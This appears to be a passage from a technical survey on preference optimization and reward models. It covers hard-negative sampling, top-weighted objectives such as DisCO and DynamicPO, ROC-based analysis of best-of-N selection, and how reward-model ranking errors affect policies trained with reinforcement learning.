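*Beyond Pairs*, by Liu and colleagues, independently tests MPO and DPO on newer models with four billion parameters, using eight sampled answers per prompt. MPO scored 90.0% on grade-school mathematics and 84.5% on competition mathematics, while DPO scored 87.1% and 82.7%. On programming problems, MPO scored 67.7% and DPO scored 68.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. DPO used only the best and worst of the eight answers, so MPO's advantage in mathematics may come from the extra answers.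 GraphDPO, which compares each good answer separately with the bad ones, scored 92.4% and 87.4% on the two mathematics tests. This suggests that pushing up every good answer helps, though GraphDPO is the team's own method and they may have tuned it more carefully than the others.

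## Does weighting the top train better models?

MPO, GraphDPO and competing methods differ in several ways, so their results don't show whether extra weight on top-ranked bad responses makes a model better. A cleaner test is to train the same model twice, changing only how the weight is divided among the bad responses. Li and colleagues ran such a test on mathematics problems in their work on DisCO. Most of the other evidence comes from recommender systems, which predict the songs, books or places a user will choose next.

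### DisCO on mathematics problems

Li and colleagues trained two small reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 40,300 mathematics problems. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. They then measured the trained models' accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts per question.

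DisCO has two versions. The basic one, DisCO-b, maximizes the average lead of correct solutions over incorrect ones, so it weights all incorrect solutions to a question equally, as GRPO does. The full version replaces the average over incorrect solutions with the soft maximum from robust optimization, which approximates partial AUC. Either version can score a solution by the average probability ratio of its tokens, as GRPO does, or by their average log-probability.

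| Training method | 1.5B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.376 | 0.513 |
| GRPO | 0.457 | 0.592 |
| TRPA (DPO's loss on fresh solutions) | 0.470 | 0.578 |
| DAPO | 0.473 | 0.570 |
| DisCO, ratio score | 0.524 | 0.627 |
| DisCO, log-probability score | 0.533 | 0.625 |

The best version of DisCO beats GRPO by 0.076 at the smaller size and by 0.035 at the larger one. These are big gains for a change of objective, but DisCO also makes three changes unrelated to the top of the ranking. It drops GRPO's difficulty factor, so hard and easy questions count as much as those of medium difficulty. It also removes the cap on token ratios and penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy only above a set limit.

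At least two of these changes help by themselves. When Li and colleagues removed the difficulty factor from GRPO, the model sooner began solving many questions on every attempt, and there were fewer questions it never solved. When they put the cap back into DisCO-b, the model's outputs lost variety early in training and its results got worse.

DisCO-b includes all three changes but not the soft maximum, so comparing it with DisCO isolates the effect of top-weighting. DisCO had the higher average in every setting, and with the ratio score at 7B its lead was clearest on the AIME, a hard competition. DisCO-b also beat every rival method the team trained, so at 1.5B with the log-probability score its average must lie between DAPO's 0.473 and DisCO's 0.533. The three changes account for at least 0.016 of the 0.076 gain over GRPO, and the soft maximum for at most 0.060. At 7B, the best rival scored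 only 0.001 more than GRPO, so the same reasoning barely narrows the soft maximum's possible share.

The soft maximum may well have contributed much less than these limits allow. It weights each incorrect solution by exp(s/τ), where s is the score, so it favors the highest-scoring ones only if scores differ by a noticeable fraction of τ. The team used τ = 1 and a KL limit of 0.0001 per token with the ratio score. For small changes, KL is about half the average squared distance of the ratio from 1, so at the limit a typical ratio is within about 0.014 of 1. Two incorrect solutions whose scores differ by 0.02 get weights that differ by 2%.

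The log-probability score gives much the same result. The team used τ = 10, and the trained models' output had an entropy of around 0.25, which implies an average log-probability of about −0.25 per token. Even if one solution scored 0.25 higher than another, its weight would be only 2.5% larger.

As the team ran it, DisCO therefore pushes on nearly the same outputs as DisCO-b. That would explain why changing τ from 0.5 to 5 with the ratio score made little difference. It is harder to explain why DisCO did better than DisCO-b in every setting. Variation between training runs could be part of the reason, but the results tables don't measure it. The DisCO results are good evidence for removing the difficulty factor and the cap, but weak evidence for weighting the top.

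Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the soft maximum. DisCO's objective is never larger than DisCO-b's, so they conclude that maximizing the first increases the second. But maximizing the first only raises a lower bound on the second, which can still fall. Suppose a correct solution scores 0, two incorrect ones score 2 and −2, and τ is 1. Moving the incorrect scores to 1 and −0.5 raises DisCO's objective from −1.32 to −0.51, but lowers DisCO-b's, the average lead, from 0 to −0.25. A developer who wants to correct the highest-scoring mistake may accept that loss.

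The benchmarks measure only the share of sampled answers that are correct. An arithmetic slip lowers the score as much as an invented theorem does, and a mistake that the model makes once in 50,000 attempts has almost no effect on the average.

### Training against hard negatives

Recommender systems offer a stronger test because they have far more bad items to choose from. The items a user chose are the positives, and the negatives are everything else in the catalog, often tens of thousands of items. Training usually pairs each positive with a few random negatives and applies the same logistic loss as Bradley–Terry training. Engineers found long ago that training works better with hard negatives, which are those the current model scores highly.

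Hard negatives were usually thought to help by speeding up training. An easy negative already ranks far below the positive, so a training step spent on it barely changes the model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation*. They compared two ways of drawing hard negatives with a method that uses every negative at every step, and so loses nothing to unlucky sampling. The hard negatives still gave clearly better recommendations on three datasets. The researchers concluded that hard negatives change what the model is trained to do, as well as how fast it learns.

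Their proof uses a result from *When AUC meets DRO*, which showed that the training loss for partial AUC is the CVaR, the average over the largest losses. Suppose the sampler draws evenly from the M highest-scoring of n negatives. For a given positive, the expected loss is then the average loss over those M negatives. Because the logistic loss grows with the negative's score, they are also the M negatives with the largest losses, so their average loss is the CVaR. The share of negatives that counts is β = M/n. Drawing from the top 400 of 40,000 negatives trains for partial AUC with β = 0.01, and drawing from all of them trains for ordinary AUC.

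Many systems instead draw each negative with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ), which gives a smooth approximation to the same objective. Shi and colleagues work out roughly which τ corresponds to which β:

τ ≈ √(V / (−2 log β)),

where V is the variance of the loss across the negatives. If V is 1, a β of 0.5 needs a τ of about 0.85, and a β of 0.01 needs about 0.33. V changes as the model learns, so a fixed τ would let β drift, and their sampler recalculates τ during training. The formula also gives a check on DisCO. With a typical deviation of 0.014 in the ratio score, V is about 0.0002, and τ = 1 corresponds to a β of 0.9999. That is ordinary AUC for all practical purposes.

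Shi and colleagues say that the negatives should be harder when K, the number of recommendations that matter, is smaller. They prove upper and lower bounds on the share of good items in the top K in terms of partial AUC with β = K/n. In their simulation of 100,000 random rankings of 200 good and 800 bad items, most measures of top-K quality had a correlation below 0.4 with AUC, but above 0.8 with partial AUC at the best β. Trained models don't produce random rankings, so the exact correlations may not carry over to them.

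The rule held on real data, where the best setting moved toward harder negatives as K fell. One dataset, Gowalla, records the places people visited. The team held back a random fifth of each user's places and measured how many appeared among the top 50 suggestions.

| How the sampler draws negatives | Gowalla | Yelp | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.5% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| Always the hardest in a random pool | 18.4% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
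| From the hardest few, number tuned | 29.9% | 17.7% | 18.3% |

Always choosing the hardest negative did worse than choosing negatives at random on Gowalla, and much worse than the tuned sampler on every dataset. The single hardest negative is too hard for a list of 50 suggestions. The first two rows come from another paper with the same setup, so small differences in training may explain some of the gap.

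A chat user normally sees one response, which corresponds to K = 1 in a recommender and suggests training with very hard negatives. The analogy is imperfect because a recommender shows its highest-scored items, while a language model samples its response from the policy. A chatbot can therefore easily show the user a bad response that ranks second, which a one-item recommender would never do.

In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu and colleagues give a different reason to prefer hard negatives. Their set-level loss approximates an exact loss that sums over every possible order of the k good items. The two losses differ by at most (k − 1) log(1 + A/B), where A and B are the sums of e^s over the good and bad items. With three good items, this bound is 1.39 when A and B are equal and 0.21 when B is nine times as large as A. Harder negatives increase B and so make the approximation more accurate, but that alone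 doesn't make the recommendations better.

### Easy negatives that hide a mistake

If hard negatives are so useful, adding more negatives of every kind should at least do no harm, since the hard ones are still among them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that it can. They trained Llama 2 7B to pick the item a user chose next from a list of 21, using a loss called DMPO that compares the good item with the plain average of the bad ones:

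−log σ( s(g) − (1/k) Σⱼ s(bⱼ) ).

On LastFM, a music dataset, accuracy was 62.2% with one negative per example and 63.3% with three, but 58.5% with fifteen. The training loss kept falling throughout.

For example, suppose the good item scores 0, one bad item scores 2 and fourteen others score −5. The average bad score is −4.53, so the loss is only 0.011 even though a bad item ranks first. Every bad item, including the top one, gets the same downward push of 0.0007. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. The share of bad items to which the model gave at least as high a probability as the good item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, when successful training should have reduced it.

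This finding supports softmax weighting, because the fault lies in the plain average and not in the use of many rejected responses. The loss for several rejected responses described earlier, which recommender researchers call S-DPO, weights each bad item by e^s. In the example, it pushes the top bad item down by 0.87 and each of the others by 0.0008. In tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy with S-DPO rose from 63.9% with one bad item to 67.5% with nineteen, without declining at any point.

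The protection weakens as the number of easy negatives grows. With 1,000 instead of fourteen, the top bad item would get 52% of S-DPO's downward push, compared with 12% under all-pairs DPO.

The LastFM curves are also less precise than they look. The test set is a tenth of the dataset's 1,220 listening sequences, so S-DPO's improvement amounts to four or five listeners. With one negative, DMPO and S-DPO both reduce to DPO, yet their results differ by 1.7 percentage points. DMPO's fall of almost five points is probably real, but its early rise of one point could easily be noise.

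Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called DynamicPO, which reselects the negatives at each step. If any bad items are more likely than the good one, the model trains only against those. Otherwise, the method sorts the bad items into three clusters by likelihood and uses the most likely cluster. It also adjusts β for each chosen item. From fifteen negatives, it kept 3.4 on average.

| Training method | LastFM | Goodreads |
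|---|---|---|
| DMPO with all 15 negatives | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Only the three hardest | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| DynamicPO without the β adjustment | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| DynamicPO | 66.6% | 67.3% |

Goodreads, a dataset of book ratings, has about five times as many sequences as LastFM, so its 14-point gain is much firmer evidence. Most of the improvement on both datasets comes from keeping the three hardest negatives, and the adaptive choice adds little. S-DPO, which already gives less weight to easy negatives, gained less than one point from DynamicPO on LastFM.

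These figures measure whether the item a user chose came first. Any other item in first place counts as the same miss, whether it bores the listener or distresses them. The selection rule doesn't account for harm either. If a reward model ranked the bleach-and-ammonia answer well below the good ones, that answer would be an easy negative, and a method that keeps only hard negatives would stop training against it.

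### When the hardest negative is a good answer

In recommender data, "negative" often means only that the user never came across the item. The user would love some of these items, and a good model will give those high scores. Shi and colleagues leave the effect of such false negatives to future work. DynamicPO targets the negatives that outscore the known good item, which may include false negatives.

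The risk of training against mislabeled responses rises quickly as the negatives get harder. Suppose 1,000 responses are labeled "bad" but 50 of them are actually good, and the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.92. A response drawn at random has a 5% chance of being mislabeled, but about 52% of the 50 highest-scored responses are mislabeled, as are about 85% of the top ten. Training only against those ten would mostly teach the model to avoid good answers.

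Labeling errors matter less for mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, than for chat, where labelers often disagree. Standard DPO on chat data trains against the lowest-rated response. That response's label is the least likely to be wrong, but the model often learns the least from it.

One compromise is to skip only the hardest negatives. In the example, about 14% of the responses ranked from 51st to 150th are mislabeled, a much smaller share than in the top 50. But skipping the top 50 leaves out about 24 responses that really are bad.

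## Which part of a reward model's ranking matters

Developers use a reward model either to pick the highest-scoring response from a batch written by the policy or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In both cases, some ranking mistakes do far more damage than others. For picking from a batch, an exact formula gives the damage.

### Picking the best of N samples

In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that how often that response is good depends only on the share of the policy's responses that are good and the score's ROC curve for that prompt.

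Write a for the share of good responses. Take a bad response, and let u be the share of bad responses that outscore it. By the definition of the ROC curve, a share ROC(u) of the good responses outscore it too. A fresh sample therefore scores below it with probability

ψ(u) = (1 − a)(1 − u) + a(1 − ROC(u)).

The bad response wins the batch if the other N − 1 samples all score below it, which happens with probability ψ(u)^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the winner, each is bad with probability 1 − a, and u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So

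accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − N(1 − a) ∫₀¹ ψ(u)^(N−1) du.

For N = 2, this reduces to a² + 2a(1 − a) · AUC. If both samples are good, the choice between them doesn't matter, and if only one is good, AUC is the chance of picking it. AUC is therefore the right measure for a developer who draws two samples.

As N grows, ψ(u)^(N−1) shrinks toward zero except where u is close to 0, so only the left-hand end of the ROC curve still counts. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches

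s·a / (s·a + 1 − a).

If some good responses outscore every bad one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy approaches 1.

Two reward models with the same AUC can therefore lead to very different results. Suppose 20% of responses are good. A top-sorting model ranks half of the good responses above everything else and orders the remaining responses at random. A bottom-sorting model ranks half of the bad responses below everything else and orders the remaining responses at random. Both have an AUC of 0.75.

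| Samples drawn | Top-sorting model | Bottom-sorting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 42% | 32% |
| 16 | 84% | 33% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 33% |

The bottom-sorting model can filter out half of the bad responses, but only a third of the remaining responses are good, and drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion.

Best-of-N succeeds whenever the top-ranked response is good, so it is a less strict test than T, the share of good responses that fail to beat the top-ranked bad one. With the two bell curves of equal width described earlier, best-of-N accuracy approaches 1 as N grows, even though T gets worse, because the ratio of good to bad responses keeps rising further out in the tail. But if the scores of bad responses are even slightly more spread out than those of good ones, bad responses dominate the far tail and accuracy approaches 0, however high the AUC.

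### When more samples make the choice worse

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Ranking by η, the chance that a response is good, always gives a concave curve, but a reward model that overrates some bad responses may not give one.

Suppose half of all responses are good, and a reward model separates good from bad perfectly, except that it ranks 1% of the bad responses above everything else. Its AUC is 0.99. Best-of-7 gives a good response 95.8% of the time, but best-of-100 does so only 61% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so less than 1% of the time, because a batch of 1,000 almost always contains an overrated response.

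A developer who tested this reward model only up to N = 7 would see steady improvement and no warning. Dorner and colleagues show that this problem is general. If a score's accuracy levels off below 1, then however many samples have been tested, there are other scores whose accuracy is nearly identical up to that point and then approaches 0 or 1.

They also study rejection sampling, in which the policy keeps writing responses until one scores above a threshold. If the threshold lets through a share u of bad responses, accuracy is a·ROC(u) / (a·ROC(u) + (1 − a)u), and the average number of samples is 1 divided by the same denominator. With the top-sorting model, a developer can set the threshold just above the highest-scored bad response. Every accepted response is then good and takes ten samples on average, while best-of-10 is right only 69% of the time. For any concave curve, rejection sampling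 does at least as well as best-of-N with the same average number of samples, and both approach the same limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the developer also limits how far sampling may move the policy from the reference model.

Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3 and Llama models both to write answers and to score them from 0 to 10. On individual questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the formulas matched the measured accuracy closely. This checks the algebra more than the formulas' ability to predict new results, because the team estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 responses they used to simulate the sampling. On one question, several scorers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples and then diverged.

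The results on whole datasets are more informative. The team had Qwen3-1.7B answer all the test questions in GSM8K and in MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. On both, rejection sampling beat best-of-N when there were few samples, but the gap closed as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples but clearly differed with more.

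A reward model's top scores can be reliable on one task and much less reliable on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested an aggregate score from a system called Weaver on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A single yes-or-no verdict from a judge model did better on GPQA, at 46–49%.

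Using more judges doesn't always help, because many of them accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on MATH-500, though it raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points on GPQA.

The ROC curve also depends on which model writes the responses. Iyengar found that the original tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A better policy makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to catch. A developer who measures a reward model's ROC curve before training may therefore need to measure it again afterwards.

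### Training against an imperfect reward

The limit that the start of the ROC curve sets on selection may also apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is 1 above a score threshold and 0 below it, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective approaches rejection sampling as β approaches zero.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out the effect of ranking mistakes when the reward is a number on a scale. They assume that the true rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response with a true reward of 0.7 is better than 70% of them. They assume the same of the proxy rewards, so the reward model can put responses in the wrong order but can't change how many get each reward.

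Let g(u) be the true reward of the responses with proxy reward u. Since the exact solution weights those responses by e^(u/β), the trained policy's expected true reward is

∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

This is their Theorem 1. For a given spread of proxy rewards, the KL divergence from the reference model depends only on β, not on which responses receive which rewards. This makes it easy to compare different ranking mistakes at the same KL divergence. At 1/β = 10 the divergence is about 1.3, roughly that of best-of-9, and at 1/β = 50 it is about 2.9, roughly that of best-of-49.

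If the reward model is perfect, g(u) = u and the expected reward is 0.900 at 1/β = 10. If it instead ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse order, a response with proxy reward u above 0.9 has a true reward of 1.9 − u, and the expected reward drops to 0.890. Reversing only the bottom tenth lowers the expected reward by about 0.000001.

The two mistakes differ so much in harm because the trained policy gives 63% of its probability to the tenth of outputs with the highest proxy rewards and less than 0.01% to the tenth with the lowest. At 1/β = 50, the highest tenth gets 99.3%. Yet each mistake misorders 1% of all pairs, so the two are equal by the pairwise count. The table adds some other mistakes, calculated from the same formula.

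| Mistake in the reward model | Pairs in the right order | Expected true reward, 1/β = 10 | Expected true reward, 1/β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 99% | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| Best 1% scored below everything | 98% | 0.890 | 0.970 |
| Worst 1% scored above everything | 98% | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 19% | 0.642 | 0.974 |

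The last row shows that the number of correctly ordered pairs can matter very little when 1/β is large. At 1/β = 50, a reward model that misorders 81% of pairs but gets the top tenth right produces a better policy than one that gets 99% of pairs right but reverses the top tenth. At 1/β = 10, the first model produces a much worse policy than the second, because its policy still gives more than a third of its probability to responses outside the top tenth, which the model ranks in reverse order. A developer who trains with a smaller 1/β should therefore care about a larger part of the ranking.

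### High proxy reward or high true reward?

In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the weight e^(u/β) grows with the *proxy* reward, so the region where accuracy matters contains whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is good. They conclude that accuracy matters in the "high-reward region", but they describe this as telling excellent responses from merely great ones, which is only part of what the theorem implies.

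The errors that Zhang and colleagues test mostly don't show this distinction. When they reverse the top of the ranking, the responses there are still the best ones, only in the wrong order. If a reward model instead puts the worst 1% of responses on top, the expected reward falls by 0.085 at 1/β = 10 and by 0.383 at 1/β = 50. Putting the best 1% at the bottom misorders the same number of pairs but lowers the expected reward by only 0.010 at both values. Overrating a few terrible answers does more damage because training makes the policy give them more often, whereas if the reward model fails to recognize a few excellent answers, the policy can still give other good ones.

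Zhang and colleagues say that accurately ranking high-quality outputs is enough to guide reinforcement learning. That holds only if the reward model also avoids giving poor outputs top scores. A developer who wants to improve a reward model should therefore look for bad responses with high scores, as well as check how finely the model distinguishes between good ones.

Assuming that true rewards are evenly spread rules out catastrophic harm, because the worst response is then barely worse than the next worst. If the worst 1% of responses instead each have a true reward of −1,000, reversing the ranking of the bottom tenth raises their combined probability at 1/β = 10 from about 0.000005 to 0.000012, which lowers the expected true reward by 0.007. This loss, which was negligible under the even spread, is now almost as large as the loss from reversing the top tenth. For harm this severe, a developer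 would want a different objective.

The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, but a real reward model may score the longer of two equally good answers higher.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested their advice with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. Another model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone. It then compared pairs of answers and added criteria to tell them apart. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A final version used great answers from a wider range of models.

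The team used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. The table gives the trained model's win rates, then how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers sampled from Qwen3-8B and on pairs of weak answers sampled from the base model.

| Rubrics refined with | General wins | Health wins | Finance wins | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
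|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theorem best. The great pair made the rubrics better at judging strong answers, while the good pair made them better at judging weak ones, and the great pair produced the better policy in all three domains. The last two rows fit the theorem less well, because diverse pairs gave slightly higher win rates despite slightly lower agreement on strong answers. These differences are small and may be noise.

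The team counted ties as wrong, and two strong answers often meet the same criteria, so the agreement figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than a coin toss. Unlike a wrong ranking, a tie doesn't push training in any direction.

Better rubrics also delayed overoptimization. In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on only one pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned to match GPT-4.1's judgments. But scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

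### A perfect ranking can still teach slowly

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* describes the end point of training and holds the spread of proxy rewards fixed. Developers usually stop before that point, and reward models differ in how far apart they score responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the gaps between scores can matter more than the ranking.

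Razin and colleagues measure reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the responses that the policy currently generates. If nearly all responses get nearly the same reward, few score far from the policy's average, so training has few responses to make much more or less likely. They prove that the time needed to improve the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

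A reward model can have low variance and still rank every pair correctly. For example, it might give all the likely responses rewards between 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order, and use the rest of its range for responses that the policy almost never writes. Training then takes arbitrarily long if the gaps are small enough.

Razin and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case, a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but trains the policy quickly. It gives one good response a high reward and the rest much lower rewards, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, because it can only order pairs correctly if they contain the favored response.

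To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, with several reward models, treating the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. One of the several was a version of ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed. It had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11, while five learned reward models had accuracies of 59 to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one learned model also worked better than training directly on the uncompressed true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

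After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate but produce slow progress, so they are weak evidence about the relationship between accuracy and progress among ordinary reward models. Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With learned reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Gaps between scores don't matter for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

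### Errors that help

Reward errors can even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy in which each response has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. If the responses share no features, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the response's probability and V is the policy's average reward. Likely responses therefore move faster than unlikely ones with the same reward.

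In one of their examples, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses share the remaining 45% and each have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.40. The mediocre response soon gets most of the probability, and progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average becomes −0.9, the best response's logit grows at 0.095, and the mediocre one's shrinks at 0.05. The policy then moves straight to the best response.

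Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved this way can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. They sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it |
| A bad response scores above the policy's average and is likelier than the best one | Harmful: progress can stall |
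| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Benign, unless the response is the best one |
| A wrong score goes to a response that the policy hardly ever writes | Benign if training is short enough |
| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

A top-weighted objective fits this table better than AUC does, because it mostly ignores low-scored bad responses. But it would still penalize the beneficial error if the mediocre response were in the good set, and no ranking objective accounts for the policy's probabilities. "Benign" means only that the error barely slows the rise in average reward, not that the response is safe.

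The beneficial error affects where developers should draw the line between good and bad. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. They gave either half a point for each instruction followed or one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half points sometimes taught the model only the easier one. In the same setting, the stricter reward taught both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because the model didn't always produce enough fully correct responses to learn from.

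### What accuracy predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, but papers define it differently. Razin and colleagues define it as the share of pairs ranked in the right order. Shang and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if the good response outscores every bad one, so their accuracy measures the top of the ranking. With one good response per prompt, this accuracy equals 1 − T.

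Current benchmarks use both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy. RewardBench 2, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes it, gives the reward model four candidate responses and tests whether it ranks the right one first. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy alongside a stricter best-of-N accuracy, in which a single ranking error fails the whole item. If each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, a reward model that misorders 10% of the good-bad pairs fails between 10% of prompts (if its errors come three to a prompt) and 30% (if each error falls on a different prompt) on the stricter measure.

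Shang and colleagues tried to improve on accuracy by ignoring errors that are probably benign. Their measure, harm-aware accuracy, also counts a prompt as correct if every bad response scores below the average proxy reward of the policy's own responses. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the increase in true reward, calculated from their published results.

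| Language model | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these figures shows a reliable link. For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical. The team started from a base model without instruction training, and the rejected responses seldom scored below the average of that model's own poor responses.

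These tests can't settle whether measuring the top of the ranking works better than counting pairs, because each prompt had only one rejected response, which makes the two measures the same. Shang and colleagues also calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the good response has to beat several rivals, and found that it correlated negatively with the increase in true reward. But the prompts there also differ from those used in training, which the team thinks explains the worse result. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with results from PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Two older benchmarks in the same comparison reached at most 0.14.

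How well a reward model works can depend heavily on the policy it trains. One of the 13 reward models, a small one from the InternLM2 family, ordered 83% of the pairs correctly. It raised the true reward more than any of the other twelve when used to train OLMo 2 1B. But when it was used to train Llama 3.2 1B, the trained model won less than 1% of comparisons with the untrained one, as judged by GPT-4. The pairs and their labels were the same in both cases, so ordinary accuracy on them couldn't have predicted both results. A short trial run with each policy probably would have predicted them.

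## Why a correct ranking can leave bad outputs likely

A policy's chance of producing a bad response is the total probability it gives to all bad responses. AUC and the top-weighted objectives measure how responses compare with each other, not this total, so a policy can rank every response correctly and still answer badly much of the time.

### Perfect order, bad answers

Suppose a policy can give ten good responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.06, and 1,000 bad ones, each with probability 0.0004. If responses are ranked by likelihood, every good response outranks every bad one, so AUC is 1 and partial AUC is 1 at any cutoff. But the probabilities of the bad responses add up to 0.4, so 40% of samples are bad.

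The bad responses could have a much higher total probability without changing the ranking. With m good and n bad responses, ranking every good one above every bad one guarantees only that the bad ones have less than n/(m + n) of the probability, which is 99% in this example. Language models are prone to this problem because there are usually far more ways to answer badly than well, and any exact wording of a long answer is very unlikely.

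A model can also rank responses very poorly and still produce mostly good ones. Suppose it gives one good response a probability of 0.99 and splits nearly all the rest among 1,000 bad responses, leaving nine other good responses less likely than any of the bad ones. The AUC is only 0.1, but 99% of samples are good.

The ranking matters more when a developer doesn't sample directly from the policy. Always taking the most likely response gives a good answer in the first example. Squaring every probability and rescaling favors likely responses, and cuts the share of bad samples from 40% to 0.4%. Real systems do this one token at a time, so the effect is less exact. The answers also become less varied.

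### Correct implicit rewards, wrong likelihoods

The same can happen when the score is DPO's implicit reward. Suppose training raises the probability of a good response from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers that of a bad one from 0.50 to 0.45. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 0.9 ≈ −0.11. The ranking is correct, but the bad response is still 225 times as likely as the good one.

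Chen and colleagues work out how far the DPO loss has to fall to correct such a pair. Suppose c is the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred one's under the reference model. The policy then orders the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). In the example, c is log 500, about 6.2. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to reach 0.43, but the change above brings it only to 0.65. With β = 1, it has to reach 0.002.

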